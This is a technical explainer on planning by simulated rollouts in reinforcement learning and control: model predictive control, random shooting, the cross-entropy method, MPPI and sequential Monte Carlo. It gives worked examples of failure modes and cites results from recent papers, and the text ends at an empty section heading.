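# Planning by simulating many copies of an agent and acting on the best-ranked future: how it works and how it fails

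## What does it mean to plan by simulating copies of oneself?

An agent that plans by simulation chooses its actions by placing copies of its present situation in a model of the world, running each copy forward under a different course of action, and ranking the copies by how well they end up. In the real world, it takes only the first step of the best-ranked run, then observes what happened and starts over. Controllers in oil refineries work this way, and so does AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. The method is attractive because a simulated crash does no damage and uses only a little computing time. But the ranking depends on predictions, and what actually happens may differ from them.

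### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the usual definitions. An *agent* is whatever chooses, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. The *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard, and an *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number measuring how good that step was. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

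Often the agent cannot observe the full state. A robot in a maze may have a door in front of its camera, but the same view could come from a dozen places. It then has to plan from its best estimate of where it is, so error can enter before the simulation begins.

What the agent tries to maximize is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later ones:

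G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, so γ = 0.95 suits an agent that expects to run for about 20 steps.

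The *model* is the planner's stand-in for the environment. Given a state and an action, it returns a predicted next state and often a reward. A programmer can write down the exact rules of a board game, while engineers fit a model of a chemical plant to test data. People also call the model a "world model", especially when a neural network has learned it, but they disagree on what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. For planning, the narrow definition above is enough.

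To make a *simulated copy*, the planner copies the agent's current state (a board position or a set of sensor readings, for example) into its model, attaches a rule for choosing later actions, and runs the model forward. This rule is called the *continuation policy*. In some game programs, it is the program's own way of playing, so the copy behaves as the program would. In a refinery controller, it is only a list of future valve settings, so "copy of oneself" is a loose description.

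The sequence of states, actions and rewards that one copy passes through is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it runs is the *horizon*. The planner ranks rollouts by a *score*, which consists of the predicted rewards and often a *terminal value* that estimates the rewards after the horizon. The agent receives the *true return*, which is what the same actions earn in the real environment, but the planner has only the scores to compare when it chooses.

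### The loop

One cycle of planning goes like this:

1. Observe the current state and copy it into the model.
2. Give each copy a candidate course of action, either a complete sequence of actions or a first action with a continuation policy to follow it.
3. Run each copy forward to the horizon.
4. Score each rollout, and average the scores of copies that tried the same candidate.
5. Carry out the first action of the best-scoring candidate in the real environment.
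6. Observe the result, drop the rest of the plan, and return to step 1.

For a candidate sequence of actions a₀ to aₙ, the score in Murphy's formulation is the expected value, under the model, of

R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) + V(sₙ₊₁)

where R is the reward for taking an action in a state and V is the terminal value. The averaging in step 4 estimates this expectation. If nothing in the model is random, one rollout per candidate is enough, since a second would come out the same. Dice, slippery floors and unpredictable customers are the reason for running many.

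In step 6, the planner discards most of the plan it has just computed and makes a new one from the latest observation. The real next state seldom matches the predicted one exactly, and replanning keeps the old plan's accumulated error out of the new plan. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control, because the horizon moves ahead as the agent does. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the same cycle in a chemical plant: the controller computes a sequence of future adjustments, sends the first one to the plant, and repeats the entire calculation at the next interval. Replanning can correct many errors, but it cannot undo damage the first step has already done.

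### Acting without lookahead

An agent can also train a policy beforehand and apply it without simulating anything when it acts. Applying the policy is far quicker than planning, but the policy has to generalize from the states it was trained on, while a planner can work from the agent's exact current state.

In a backgammon experiment, the same neural network played much better when it was used to simulate games before each move. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025; written in 1996) describes a very simple network whose only input was the number of checkers at each point on the board. It chose a move in about 0.2 milliseconds and lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong program playing at its most basic level. Tesauro and Galperin then used the network as a continuation policy. For each legal move (about twenty in a typical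 position), the computer played the game out to the end many times with random dice, with the network moving for both sides. It then chose the move with the best average result. The loss shrank to 0.01 points per game, which is within the margin of error of an even match. A somewhat better network went from losing 0.32 points per game to winning 0.04.

The simple network now took five seconds to choose each move on 32 supercomputer processors. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that each decision required about a million moves by the network.

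Backgammon suits this method because the program has the exact rules and dice probabilities. But the rollouts simulated the wrong opponent, using the weak network to play the other side when the real opponent was TD-Gammon. The rollouts improved play despite this error, which is encouraging, but other errors may not be as harmless.

A middle course is to use the model to train the policy, then act without the model. Murphy calls this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. The best-known examples are the Dreamer systems, which learn a model and then improve a policy on trajectories the model generates. For DreamerV4, the latest of them in Murphy's survey, researchers trained the model on 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, along with their recorded key presses and mouse movements. The policy first learned to imitate the human players, then improved entirely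 through simulation in the model. PlaNet, Dreamer's forerunner, used its learned model for MPC instead, so the two approaches differ more in when they simulate than in what kind of model they use.

When a policy is trained inside the model, the simulation happens during training instead of when the agent acts. The model's errors shape the policy during that training, so correcting the model afterwards doesn't change the policy until someone retrains it. Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaZero searches before every move and uses the results to train the network that guides later searches.

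### A delivery robot and a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot stands where two routes divide. The long route is dry and safe, and a delivery that way is worth 6 once the lost time is counted in. The short route crosses a wet patch. A delivery that way is worth 10, but a fall costs 100 and forfeits the delivery. The real chance of a fall is 10%, so on average the short route is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

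and the robot should go the long way round. It can still end up on the wet floor, for three reasons that have little to do with one another.

The model may be wrong. If it comes from data gathered in a dry month, it might put the chance of a fall at 1%. The short route then scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, which is above 6. A smaller error could have the same effect, since any estimate below about 3.6% makes the short route score higher.

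The planner can also choose wrongly with an accurate model if it simulates too few copies. Suppose the robot simulates twenty copies taking the short route, each with the correct 10% chance of falling. The chance that none of them falls is 0.9^20, or about 12%. When that happens, the short route scores a perfect 10 and the robot takes it. A single fall would have lowered the average to 4.5, and the robot would have chosen the other route. So even with a flawless model, the planner makes the wrong choice about one time in eight. With a hundred copies, the chance drops below 1%.

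Simulating more copies brings the score closer to what the model implies, even when the model is wrong. In this case, that makes the robot's choice worse. With the 1% model and twenty copies, at least one copy falls about 18% of the time, in which case the robot takes the safe route by luck. With a hundred copies, the robot picks the wet floor about 98% of the time.

The horizon may also be too short. If the wet patch is twelve steps down the short route and the copies run for only eight, no copy falls, no matter how accurate the model is or how many copies there are. No copy completes a delivery either, so the ranking depends on the terminal value. An obvious choice for that value is the distance left to the customer, which favours the short route. Replanning offers some protection. After a few real steps the patch comes within the horizon, and the robot can turn back with only some time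 lost, if it still has room to turn.

Chess programs have the same problem. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave the example of an exchange of queens. White captures Black's queen and is a queen ahead until Black recaptures on the next move. A search that stops between the two captures scores an even trade as a large gain for White. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the position had settled, and only then scoring it.

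All three faults can leave the robot lying on a wet floor, but the remedy could be better data, more copies, or longer rollouts (failing that, a terminal value that accounts for wet floors). A real planner also compares many more than two routes, which gives errors more chances to determine which route scores highest.

### A short history

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that animals carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. In the 1950s, dynamic programming provided an exact planning method, which computes the value of each state by working backwards from the states that can follow it. This is practical only when there are few enough states, and chess has far too many. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play from the opening position. He proposed looking ahead a fixed number of moves, scoring the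 resulting positions with a rough formula (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on), and working back to the best first move, assuming the opponent always finds the best reply. Control engineers separately developed a similar scheme. As Qin and Badgwell recount, Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus set out the cycle of measuring, planning, acting briefly and measuring again. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own version in 1973. Three years later, Richalet and colleagues published the first account of industrial applications, including a steam generator and a PVC plant. Around the turn of the century, Qin and Badgwell counted 4,542 applications in vendors' reports, 1,985 of them in oil refining; Rawlings reprints the count in *MPC*.

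Random simulation came in with games of chance. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) presented rollouts, spread over many processors, as a way to improve a backgammon program's decisions during play. Go has no dice, but nobody had found a good formula for scoring its positions, so programs averaged the results of random games instead. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) gave Monte-Carlo tree search its name. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, stored its random games in a tree and directed later games towards the moves that had done well. It won a computer-Go tournament on the small 9 × 9 board, though Coulom attributed much of that to luck over six rounds, and in longer matches it still lost about two games in three to the established program GNU Go. In 2016 AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks and beat Lee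 Sedol, one of the world's best players. These programs all simulated with the exact rules of their game. Learned models had existed since Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1990, which trained a policy on both real and simulated experience. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, brought them into tree search by learning to predict the rewards, values and moves that the search needs. A planner that uses a learned model can have too few copies or too short a horizon, like any other planner, and its model can also be wrong.

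## How does a planner choose among many independent simulated copies?

A delivery robot choosing between two routes can simulate both, but a robot arm has no ready list of plans to try. Each of its actions is a set of numbers, perhaps one per joint, and a plan is a sequence of dozens of actions, so the planner must first generate candidates. It usually draws them at random, runs a simulated copy through each one, and reduces the results to a single plan. The copies don't exchange information while they run, and a copy that crashes early is not replaced, unlike in planners that delete such copies and clone better ones.

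Control engineers usually rank rollouts by *cost*, the score with its sign reversed, so the best rollout has the lowest cost. In the formulas below, S(a) is the cost of a plan a = (a₀, …, aₙ).

Researchers have given separate names to many planners that sample their candidates. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) sorts these planners mainly by how they draw the candidates (the *proposal*) and how they turn the costs into a plan (the *update rule*).

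### Keeping the best candidate

The simplest planner is *random shooting*:

1. Draw N action sequences a¹, …, aᴺ at random from the permitted range.
2. Run a copy through each and add up its cost.
3. Pick a* = argmin S(aⁱ), the sequence with the lowest cost, and execute its first action.

Random guessing works for short plans with few numbers. Suppose a plan succeeds only if every number falls in the correct half of its range. With 10 numbers, one random plan in 1,024 succeeds. With 50, about one in 10¹⁵ does, which is too rare to find by guessing in practice.

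*Predictive sampling* searches near its current plan, μ. It draws candidates aⁱ = μ + εⁱ, where εⁱ is Gaussian noise, and makes the best-ranked candidate the new μ. This lets the planner improve in small steps, but it uses only the best rollout and discards the information in the other N − 1.

### Refitting to the best few

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) uses a group of good candidates to decide where to look next:

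1. Choose a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the plan.
2. Draw N sequences from those Gaussians and run a copy through each.
3. Keep the K sequences with the lowest costs, the *elites*.
4. Refit the Gaussians to the elites: μ = (1/K) Σ aⁱ and σ² = (1/K) Σ (aⁱ − μ)², summing over the elites only.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then execute the first action of μ.

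*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) compared CEM with random shooting on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Both planners used the exact simulator as their model and considered 2,500 candidates per decision, so only the search differed. Random shooting drew all the candidates at once, while CEM drew them in five rounds of 500 and did significantly better.

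CEM uses only the candidates' ranking, so a candidate that narrowly makes the elite counts as much as the best one, and changing the costs has no effect if their order stays the same. The main danger is that σ shrinks too soon, after which new candidates are all nearly identical. Some planners therefore set a minimum σ.

### Averaging by cost

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) lets every rollout contribute, but the cheap ones far more than the expensive ones. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) gives the steps for a drone:

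1. Take the current plan μ and draw N noise sequences εⁱ.
2. Run a copy through each plan μ + εⁱ and compute its cost Sᵢ.
3. Give each rollout the weight wᵢ = exp(−(Sᵢ − S_min)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−(Sⱼ − S_min)/λ).
4. Replace μ with μ + Σ wᵢεⁱ and execute its first action.

Here S_min is the lowest cost in the batch. Subtracting it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change, but it stops the exponentials from becoming too small for the computer to represent. The *temperature* λ sets how sharply the weights favour low-cost rollouts.

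Take four rollouts of a small vehicle with costs 1, 2, 4 and 8, and set λ = 1.

| Cost | exp(−(cost − 1)) | Weight | First steering angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | +10° |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | +4° |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.04 | −6° |
| 8 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | −20° |

The weighted average steering angle is about +7.9°. From the same four rollouts, predictive sampling would steer +10°, and CEM with two elites would move its mean to +7°. At λ = 0.1, the best rollout gets nearly all the weight, and MPPI also steers +10°. At λ = 10, the weights range only from 0.32 down to 0.16, and the vehicle goes almost straight ahead. Doubling every cost has the same effect as halving λ, so engineers must retune λ whenever they rescale the costs.

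Garrett and colleagues use a probabilistic interpretation of the exponential, in which a plan with cost S counts as "optimal" with probability exp(−S) and the proposal is a prior belief about which plan to follow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plan given that it is optimal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−S). MPPI's average estimates the mean of that distribution. The mean can be a poor summary when the good plans fall into two separate groups.

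### When the average is worse than every good plan

Put a pillar in front of the vehicle. Steering 30° left passes it at a cost of 1, and so does steering 30° right. Driving straight ahead hits it, at a cost of 100. If the planner draws equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand plans, the two sides get equal weight, and the average angle is

½ × 30° + ½ × (−30°) = 0°

so the vehicle drives into the pillar. The model is not at fault here. Any copy that drove straight ahead crashed and got a weight of practically zero, yet straight ahead is where the average points. More copies don't help, and may even hurt, because a larger sample balances the two sides more exactly.

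*Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (Patrick and Bakolas, 2024) gives several examples of the problem. The paper's remedy is to sort the rollouts into clusters of similar trajectories, which makes an unsafe average less likely. A very low temperature would usually help too, by putting most of the weight on one plan, since two sampled plans seldom score exactly the same. But MPPI would then be little more than predictive sampling. Another safeguard is to simulate the averaged plan in one extra copy before executing it.

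CEM also averages, so the plan from its first refit can head straight at the pillar. But it then samples again, and once more of the elites pass on one side, the next round draws more candidates from that side. It will often settle on left or right, though it may run out of rounds first. Predictive sampling avoids the problem because it only executes plans that some copy has tried.

It is less clear how much this matters on real hardware. Garrett and colleagues had a robot arm push a T-shaped block to a goal position from 20 starting positions, using the same proposal with both update rules. Picking the best plan succeeded in 18 trials (90%) and MPPI's average in 15 (75%), a difference that could easily be luck.

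### Getting more out of each copy

Consecutive decisions tend to be alike, so most planners start from the previous solution, which is called a *warm start*. The planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) drops the step it has just executed, moves the rest of the old plan forward, fills the empty last place with zeros and samples around the result. It then needs only three rounds of CEM per decision. A warm start also makes the vehicle less likely to swerve between the left and the right of the pillar each time it replans. However, the search stays near the old plan even when a new observation means that a quite different plan is needed.

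The noise can also be correlated from step to step. If five successive commands each get independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the copies jitter but seldom try a long push in one direction. *Coloured noise* varies slowly from step to step, so the copies try more sustained movements. Researchers call CEM with this noise iCEM, but Garrett and colleagues found no overall advantage for it over plain CEM on four simulated machines.

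A terminal value can help when the goal lies beyond the horizon. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests this on a navigation task called TwoRoom with two learned models, LeWM and PLDM. Both predict *latent states*, which are a neural network's compressed descriptions of images. CEM ran 9,000 rollouts of 25 steps and scored them either by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's, or by a learned estimate of value. For goals 100 steps away, the learned value raised success from 13% to 73% with LeWM but made no real difference with PLDM (52% against 49%). For goals within the horizon, it raised success to 100% with both models, from 84% and 93%. Distance in latent space can therefore misrepresent how far away the goal is, to a degree that depends on the model.

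The largest gains come from better proposals. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) gave a planner the exact simulator of a small humanoid robot with 20 joints, 2,000 samples and a horizon of 30 steps. With Gaussian proposals, CEM scored 13 at walking forward, while a well-trained agent scores about 480. The planner couldn't make the robot walk even with a perfect model, because random commands to 20 joints almost never produce walking.

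They then drew the candidates from a policy that had learned to imitate a successful agent's movements without seeing the task's goal. That policy scored 277 by itself, and 338 when CEM searched around it with a learned model. On a harder task, where the robot had to strike a series of target poses, planning raised the score from 36 to 100, far below the 730 that a good agent scores. Planning didn't always help. With the exact simulator, CEM scored only 187 at walking forward, less than the policy it started from.

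A person can also write the proposal by hand. For the block-pushing task, Garrett and colleagues wrote a short program that moves towards the block 40% of the time, jumps to a point around it 20% of the time, and otherwise wanders. In simulation with one obstacle, a planner that drew 16 copies from this program and kept the best one succeeded in 96% of trials. The best planner with Gaussian noise succeeded in 81% with 2,048 copies. With seven obstacles, every planner using the program succeeded at least 92% of the time, whichever update rule it used, while predictive sampling and CEM with Gaussian noise almost always failed. The program in effect did much of the planning, because it contains what a person knows about pushing blocks. For a different task, someone would have to write another program or train a policy instead.

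### Planning with learned models

Chua and colleagues built a planner, PETS, around a learned model made of five neural networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the same experience. For every candidate sequence, PETS runs 20 copies, assigns each copy to one of the networks, and averages the predicted rewards. CEM uses these averages to search for a good sequence. Where there is little data, the networks' predictions differ and the copies spread out, so the average does not depend on a single network's prediction. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than PPO, two standard methods that learn a policy without a model. PlaNet, also from 2018, extended the approach to camera images. Its network compressed each image into a latent state, and CEM planned using predicted latent states and rewards, without generating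 future images.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combines most of the techniques above in one planner. For each action, it runs six rounds (eight for machines with many joints) of 512 copies, each simulated three steps ahead. A learned policy supplies 24 of the candidates, and the rest are sampled from Gaussians initially centred on the previous solution, shifted by one step. The planner keeps the 64 best candidates, averages them with exponential weights as MPPI does, and refits μ and σ, keeping σ at or above 0.05. Six rounds make 3,072 rollouts per action, but they are so short that a learned terminal value has to account for nearly all future reward.

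Using the same settings for every task, TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks. It succeeded in more than 60% of attempts to pick up objects from a set of 74, while the other methods failed to learn this task in the time allowed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s for continuous control, but describes reliability in deployment as an open problem.

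In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this kind of planning to control real robot arms in laboratories that had contributed no training data. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the effect of an arm's movements. A person specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result. The planner scores each action by the distance between the latent state the model predicts and that of the photograph. CEM minimizes this distance with 800 samples in each of ten rounds, looking one action ahead, and each action can move the hand by at most about 13 cm.

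The table shows success rates over ten trials per task in one of the two laboratories. Octo is a policy that maps images straight to actions without planning. Cosmos is a much larger model that generates video, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the same robot recordings and planned with it in the same way.

| | Planning time per action | Reach | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box |
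| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octo | none | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 16 seconds | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The comparison with Cosmos varies both the model and the number of samples, because Cosmos is so slow that it had only 80 samples per round. The advantage over Octo on the cup is large even given only ten trials. Picking and placing usually takes planning well beyond one action, but here people did that part by supplying three photographs (the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place). The planner only had to move towards each in turn.

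Sixteen seconds is also a long time for a robot. Chua and colleagues considered anything slower than 20 decisions per second, or 50 milliseconds each, undesirable. Planners that use ordinary physics software already meet that standard. Most of those that Garrett and colleagues tested on simulated machines took about 20 milliseconds per decision. Planners that use learned models of images are still slower, but the gap is slowly narrowing. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) used 96 candidates and three rounds of CEM for robot manipulation. A model that predicted half a second ahead, applied four times in a row, took 7.6 seconds per plan and completed 40% of the tests. A model trained to predict up to two seconds ahead took 3.2 seconds and completed 57%.

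To test whether the model is to blame when such a system fails, *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes only the planner. It studies three published latent world models on block pushing and two navigation tasks. In the main set-up, the standard planner for block pushing draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts, and each plan contains 50 numbers. The model takes actions in blocks of five, but the planner adds independent noise to each of the five, so sustained movements get only a fifth of the exploration. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and held it for all five steps.

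The new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, cost functions and number of rollouts. The old search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures (at least 38%, allowing for chance). On a navigation task called Wall, the new planner removed 11 of the 13 failures of a model called DINO-WM, while replacing DINO-WM's predictor with that of a newer model, DDP-WM, removed two. So researchers who rank world models by how often planning succeeds are partly ranking planners. Coloured noise did not reproduce the gain on block pushing or on Wall.

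Holding actions can reduce success when the planner executes a single sampled plan instead of an average. When Yin and colleagues tried this with another search method, success at block pushing fell. About 35% of the five-step movements in its plans went outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM. Although averaging can steer a vehicle into a pillar, it can also keep a plan's movements within that range.

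### Following the slope instead

Some planners, such as Dream-MPC, use gradients. If the model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how the cost would change with every number in the plan, and move them all a little way downhill:

a ← a − η∇S(a)

where ∇S is the slope of the cost and η the size of the step. One rollout then gives a direction for all 50 numbers, which a sampling planner has to piece together from many. But the slope leads only to the nearest low point, on whichever side of the pillar the plan began. It is also no use where the cost is flat. If the cost depends only on where the block is, a hand that has not yet touched it gets no hint about which way to move. A fixed penalty for collisions has the same defect, while MPPI can use one without difficulty. Latent models may suit gradients better than physical contact does: in one reaching task, Assran and colleagues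 found that V-JEPA 2-AC's cost was fairly smooth and locally bowl-shaped. They suggest gradients as one way to cut the 16 seconds.

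## What changes when weak copies are deleted and strong ones cloned?

Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 copies of a robot arm for 28 steps each, and 900 of them hit an obstacle within the first five steps. If the copies are independent, the planner still runs all 1,000 to the end, and in effect chooses among the other 100. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) planning deletes failing copies during the simulation and replaces them with clones of better ones. The method comes from statistics, where it is used to estimate a changing state, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Statisticians call a weighted copy a *particle*, and planners use the same word.

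### Weights and resampling

An SMC planner moves all its particles forward together:

1. Place K particles in the current state, with equal weights.
2. Extend every particle by one step. The proposal supplies an action and the model returns the next state.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by exp(reward) for that step, or exp(−cost), then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, *resample*: draw K new particles from the old ones, with each old particle's weight as its chance of being picked on every draw. Then make all the weights equal again.
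5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the horizon.
6. Trace each survivor back to the first action in its ancestry. The total weight of the survivors that share a first action is the planner's probability of choosing that action.

The usual measure of unevenness in step 4 is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

With four equal weights of 0.25, the effective sample size is 1/0.25 = 4. If one particle has all the weight, it is 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1/0.52, or about 1.9, so the four particles are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. A cost only 1.95 lower than the others' is enough to make a particle's weight seven times theirs. A common rule is to resample when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, which is 2 here, so these weights would trigger resampling.

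When the planner resamples these four particles, the strong one gets 2.8 of the four new places on average. Each weak one has a 34% chance of surviving, and there is a 24% chance that all four new particles are clones of the strong one. The clones start out identical and become useful only when they take different actions. Until then, resampling has only added noise, as de Vries, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*. This is a reason to resample only when the weights are quite uneven.

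Deleting particles early also penalizes plans that start badly and end well. A robot on a long but safe route pays for the detour at once and collects its reward only on delivery, by which time its particle may be gone. Many SMC planners therefore weight each step by its *advantage*, which in its simplest form is

r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V estimates the future reward from a state, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The advantage measures how much better things look after the step than before it. Over a whole rollout the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward plus the value of the last state minus that of the first. The final ranking therefore includes a terminal value, and a particle on a promising detour gets credit for it sooner. But if V is wrong, the planner deletes the wrong particles.

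### Planning as inference

The exponential weights come from treating planning as inference. MPPI already treats a plan with cost S as "optimal" with probability exp(−S). Because S is a sum over steps, exp(−S) is a product with one factor per step, and a planner can multiply the factors in as it goes. *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Piche, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used this to build a planner whose particles approximate the distribution of future trajectories, given that those trajectories are optimal. As de Vries and colleagues explain, exact inference would produce the policy that earns the most reward after a penalty for departing from the *prior*, the policy the planner started from. That policy is at least as good as the prior, but it is not the best possible one.

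The exponential also gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 for certain and another gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. The second action is worth 2 on average, but the inference formula values it at ln(½e⁴ + ½e⁰), or about 3.3, and so ranks it above the certain 3. The problem disappears if nothing in the model is random. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, drop the inference framework and derive the weights from ordinary expected values.

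### What resampling achieves, and what the proposal does

Garrett and colleagues sort sampling planners by the proposal, the update rule, and a third independent choice, the *resampling threshold* ρ. The planner resamples when the effective sample size drops below ρK. At ρ = 0 it never resamples, and the particles are independent copies again.

| Planner | Proposal | ρ | Update rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
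| Predictive sampling | Gaussian noise around the current plan | 0 | Keep the best plan |
| MPPI | Gaussian noise around the current plan | 0 | Average by weight |
| Cross-entropy method | Gaussian noise around the current plan | 0 | Average the elites |
| Piche and colleagues | Learned policy | 1 | Draw one plan at random |

The clearest test of resampling is a simulated driving task in which only ρ varies. A car has to cross a field of obstacles, and the field grows with the length of the plan. Each planner had 1,024 particles and 20 rounds of refinement on each of 128 maps. With plans of 5 control points and the keep-the-best rule, resampling cut the share of plans that hit something from 12% to 3%. With 28 control points, it cut the share from 95% to 66%, and the median final distance from the goal fell from 8.6 to 2.2. The cross-entropy method without resampling got closer to the goal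 than any other planner, with a median distance of 1.3, but it drove almost straight there and collided on 98% of the maps. The cars followed their plans without replanning, so a real controller would probably crash less often than these planners did.

On other tasks, the proposal mattered more. Garrett and colleagues had a seven-jointed arm find collision-free movements in 700 simulated problems. Planners with Gaussian noise solved 13–36% of them, depending on the update rule. A hand-written proposal raised this to 78–86%, and resampling added 4 to 7 percentage points. The proposal mixes small random steps, random joint positions, and the goal position. About a third of its draws are the goal, so the size of the gain is not surprising.

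The same pattern is clearer in the task of pushing a T-shaped block, both in simulation and on a real arm. On the real arm with Gaussian noise, predictive sampling and MPPI each succeeded 10% of the time, and the cross-entropy method 15%. Replacing the noise with the hand-written program raised predictive sampling's success rate to 90%, and the researchers credit the program for these gains. With one simulated obstacle and only 16 particles, resampling cut the program's success rate from 96% to 64%. Sixteen particles provide little variety, and cloning reduces it further.

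Resampling made almost no difference on four standard control tasks with short horizons, where it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to decisions that took a little over 20. It seems most worthwhile when plans are long, failures show up early, and there are more than enough particles.

### When all the survivors share a first action

If two particles begin by turning left, two begin by turning right, and both directions are equally good, there is a one-in-eight chance (2 × ½⁴) that resampling leaves all four on the same side. If they split three to one instead, there is a 32% chance that one side disappears at the next resampling. A first action that has lost all its particles never comes back, because particles only move forward and can't choose their first action again.

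After enough rounds of resampling, every surviving copy descends from the same first action, whether that action won on merit or by luck. This is called *path degeneracy*, and once it happens, simulating further ahead cannot change the planner's choice. It also distorts training when a program trains a policy on the planner's choices, as AlphaZero does, because the planner assigns a probability of 100% to one action and zero to all the others, even when some were nearly as good. Simulating further ahead also makes the estimates noisier, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps and a fixed number of copies covers a shrinking share of them.

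De Vries and colleagues found that particles are also wasted when a simulated game ends, because they stay in the final state and collect no more reward. Resampling should remove them, but if rewards are rare, the particles still in play may be earning nothing either, so all the weights are similar. Their planner sends the finished particles back to an earlier state. It also steers its proposal towards actions with a high estimated value, within a set distance of the learned policy, so that fewer particles need replacing. To counter path degeneracy, it stores the last estimated return for every first action, including those with no surviving particles.

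Oren and colleagues go further and average these estimates over all depths. At each depth, their planner takes the particles that share a first action and averages their rewards so far plus the estimated value of the state they have reached. An action that loses all its particles keeps the average it had, while the estimates for the remaining actions continue to improve.

Their full method, Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo Tree Search (TSMCTS), also holds a knockout competition among the first actions. Say it has 16 particles, a depth of 6 and four candidate actions:

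1. Each action gets four particles, which run three steps ahead.
2. The planner keeps the two actions that look best.
3. It returns to the current state and gives each of them eight new particles, which again run three steps.
4. It combines the estimates from both rounds, weighting each by its number of particles. An action that scored 5 with four particles and 8 with eight gets (4 × 5 + 8 × 8)/12 = 7.

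Each round takes 48 simulated steps, so two rounds take 96, the same as running 16 particles for six steps. Particles with different first actions never compete for places, so an unlucky draw cannot eliminate an action. However, no particle is simulated more than about half as far ahead.

Oren and colleagues tested the method on the game Snake, a partly scrambled Rubik's cube and three simulated walking robots. They used the planner to supply training targets for a policy and measured how well the agent learned. Ordinary SMC did best at a depth of six and got worse beyond it, while TSMCTS kept improving with depth. In Snake, TSMCTS's estimates also varied much less between runs of the planner. With 24 simulated steps per decision, TSMCTS learned as well as or better than both earlier SMC planners and a modern form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on every task except the Rubik's cube, where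 it matched MCTS only by the end of training. MCTS also took roughly twice as long, because SMC can move all its particles at once on a graphics processor.

It is less clear that cloning caused the gains. In that comparison, TSMCTS had four particles and four candidate actions, so each action got one particle in the first round and each remaining action got two in the second. The particles ran for three steps per round, but the paper's settings specify resampling every fourth step, so no particle would have been cloned. The gains would have to come from restarting, averaging and dropping weak first actions. All the agents also planned with an exact model of their environment, so the results don't show how well any of these planners works with an inaccurate one.

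### Fractal Monte Carlo

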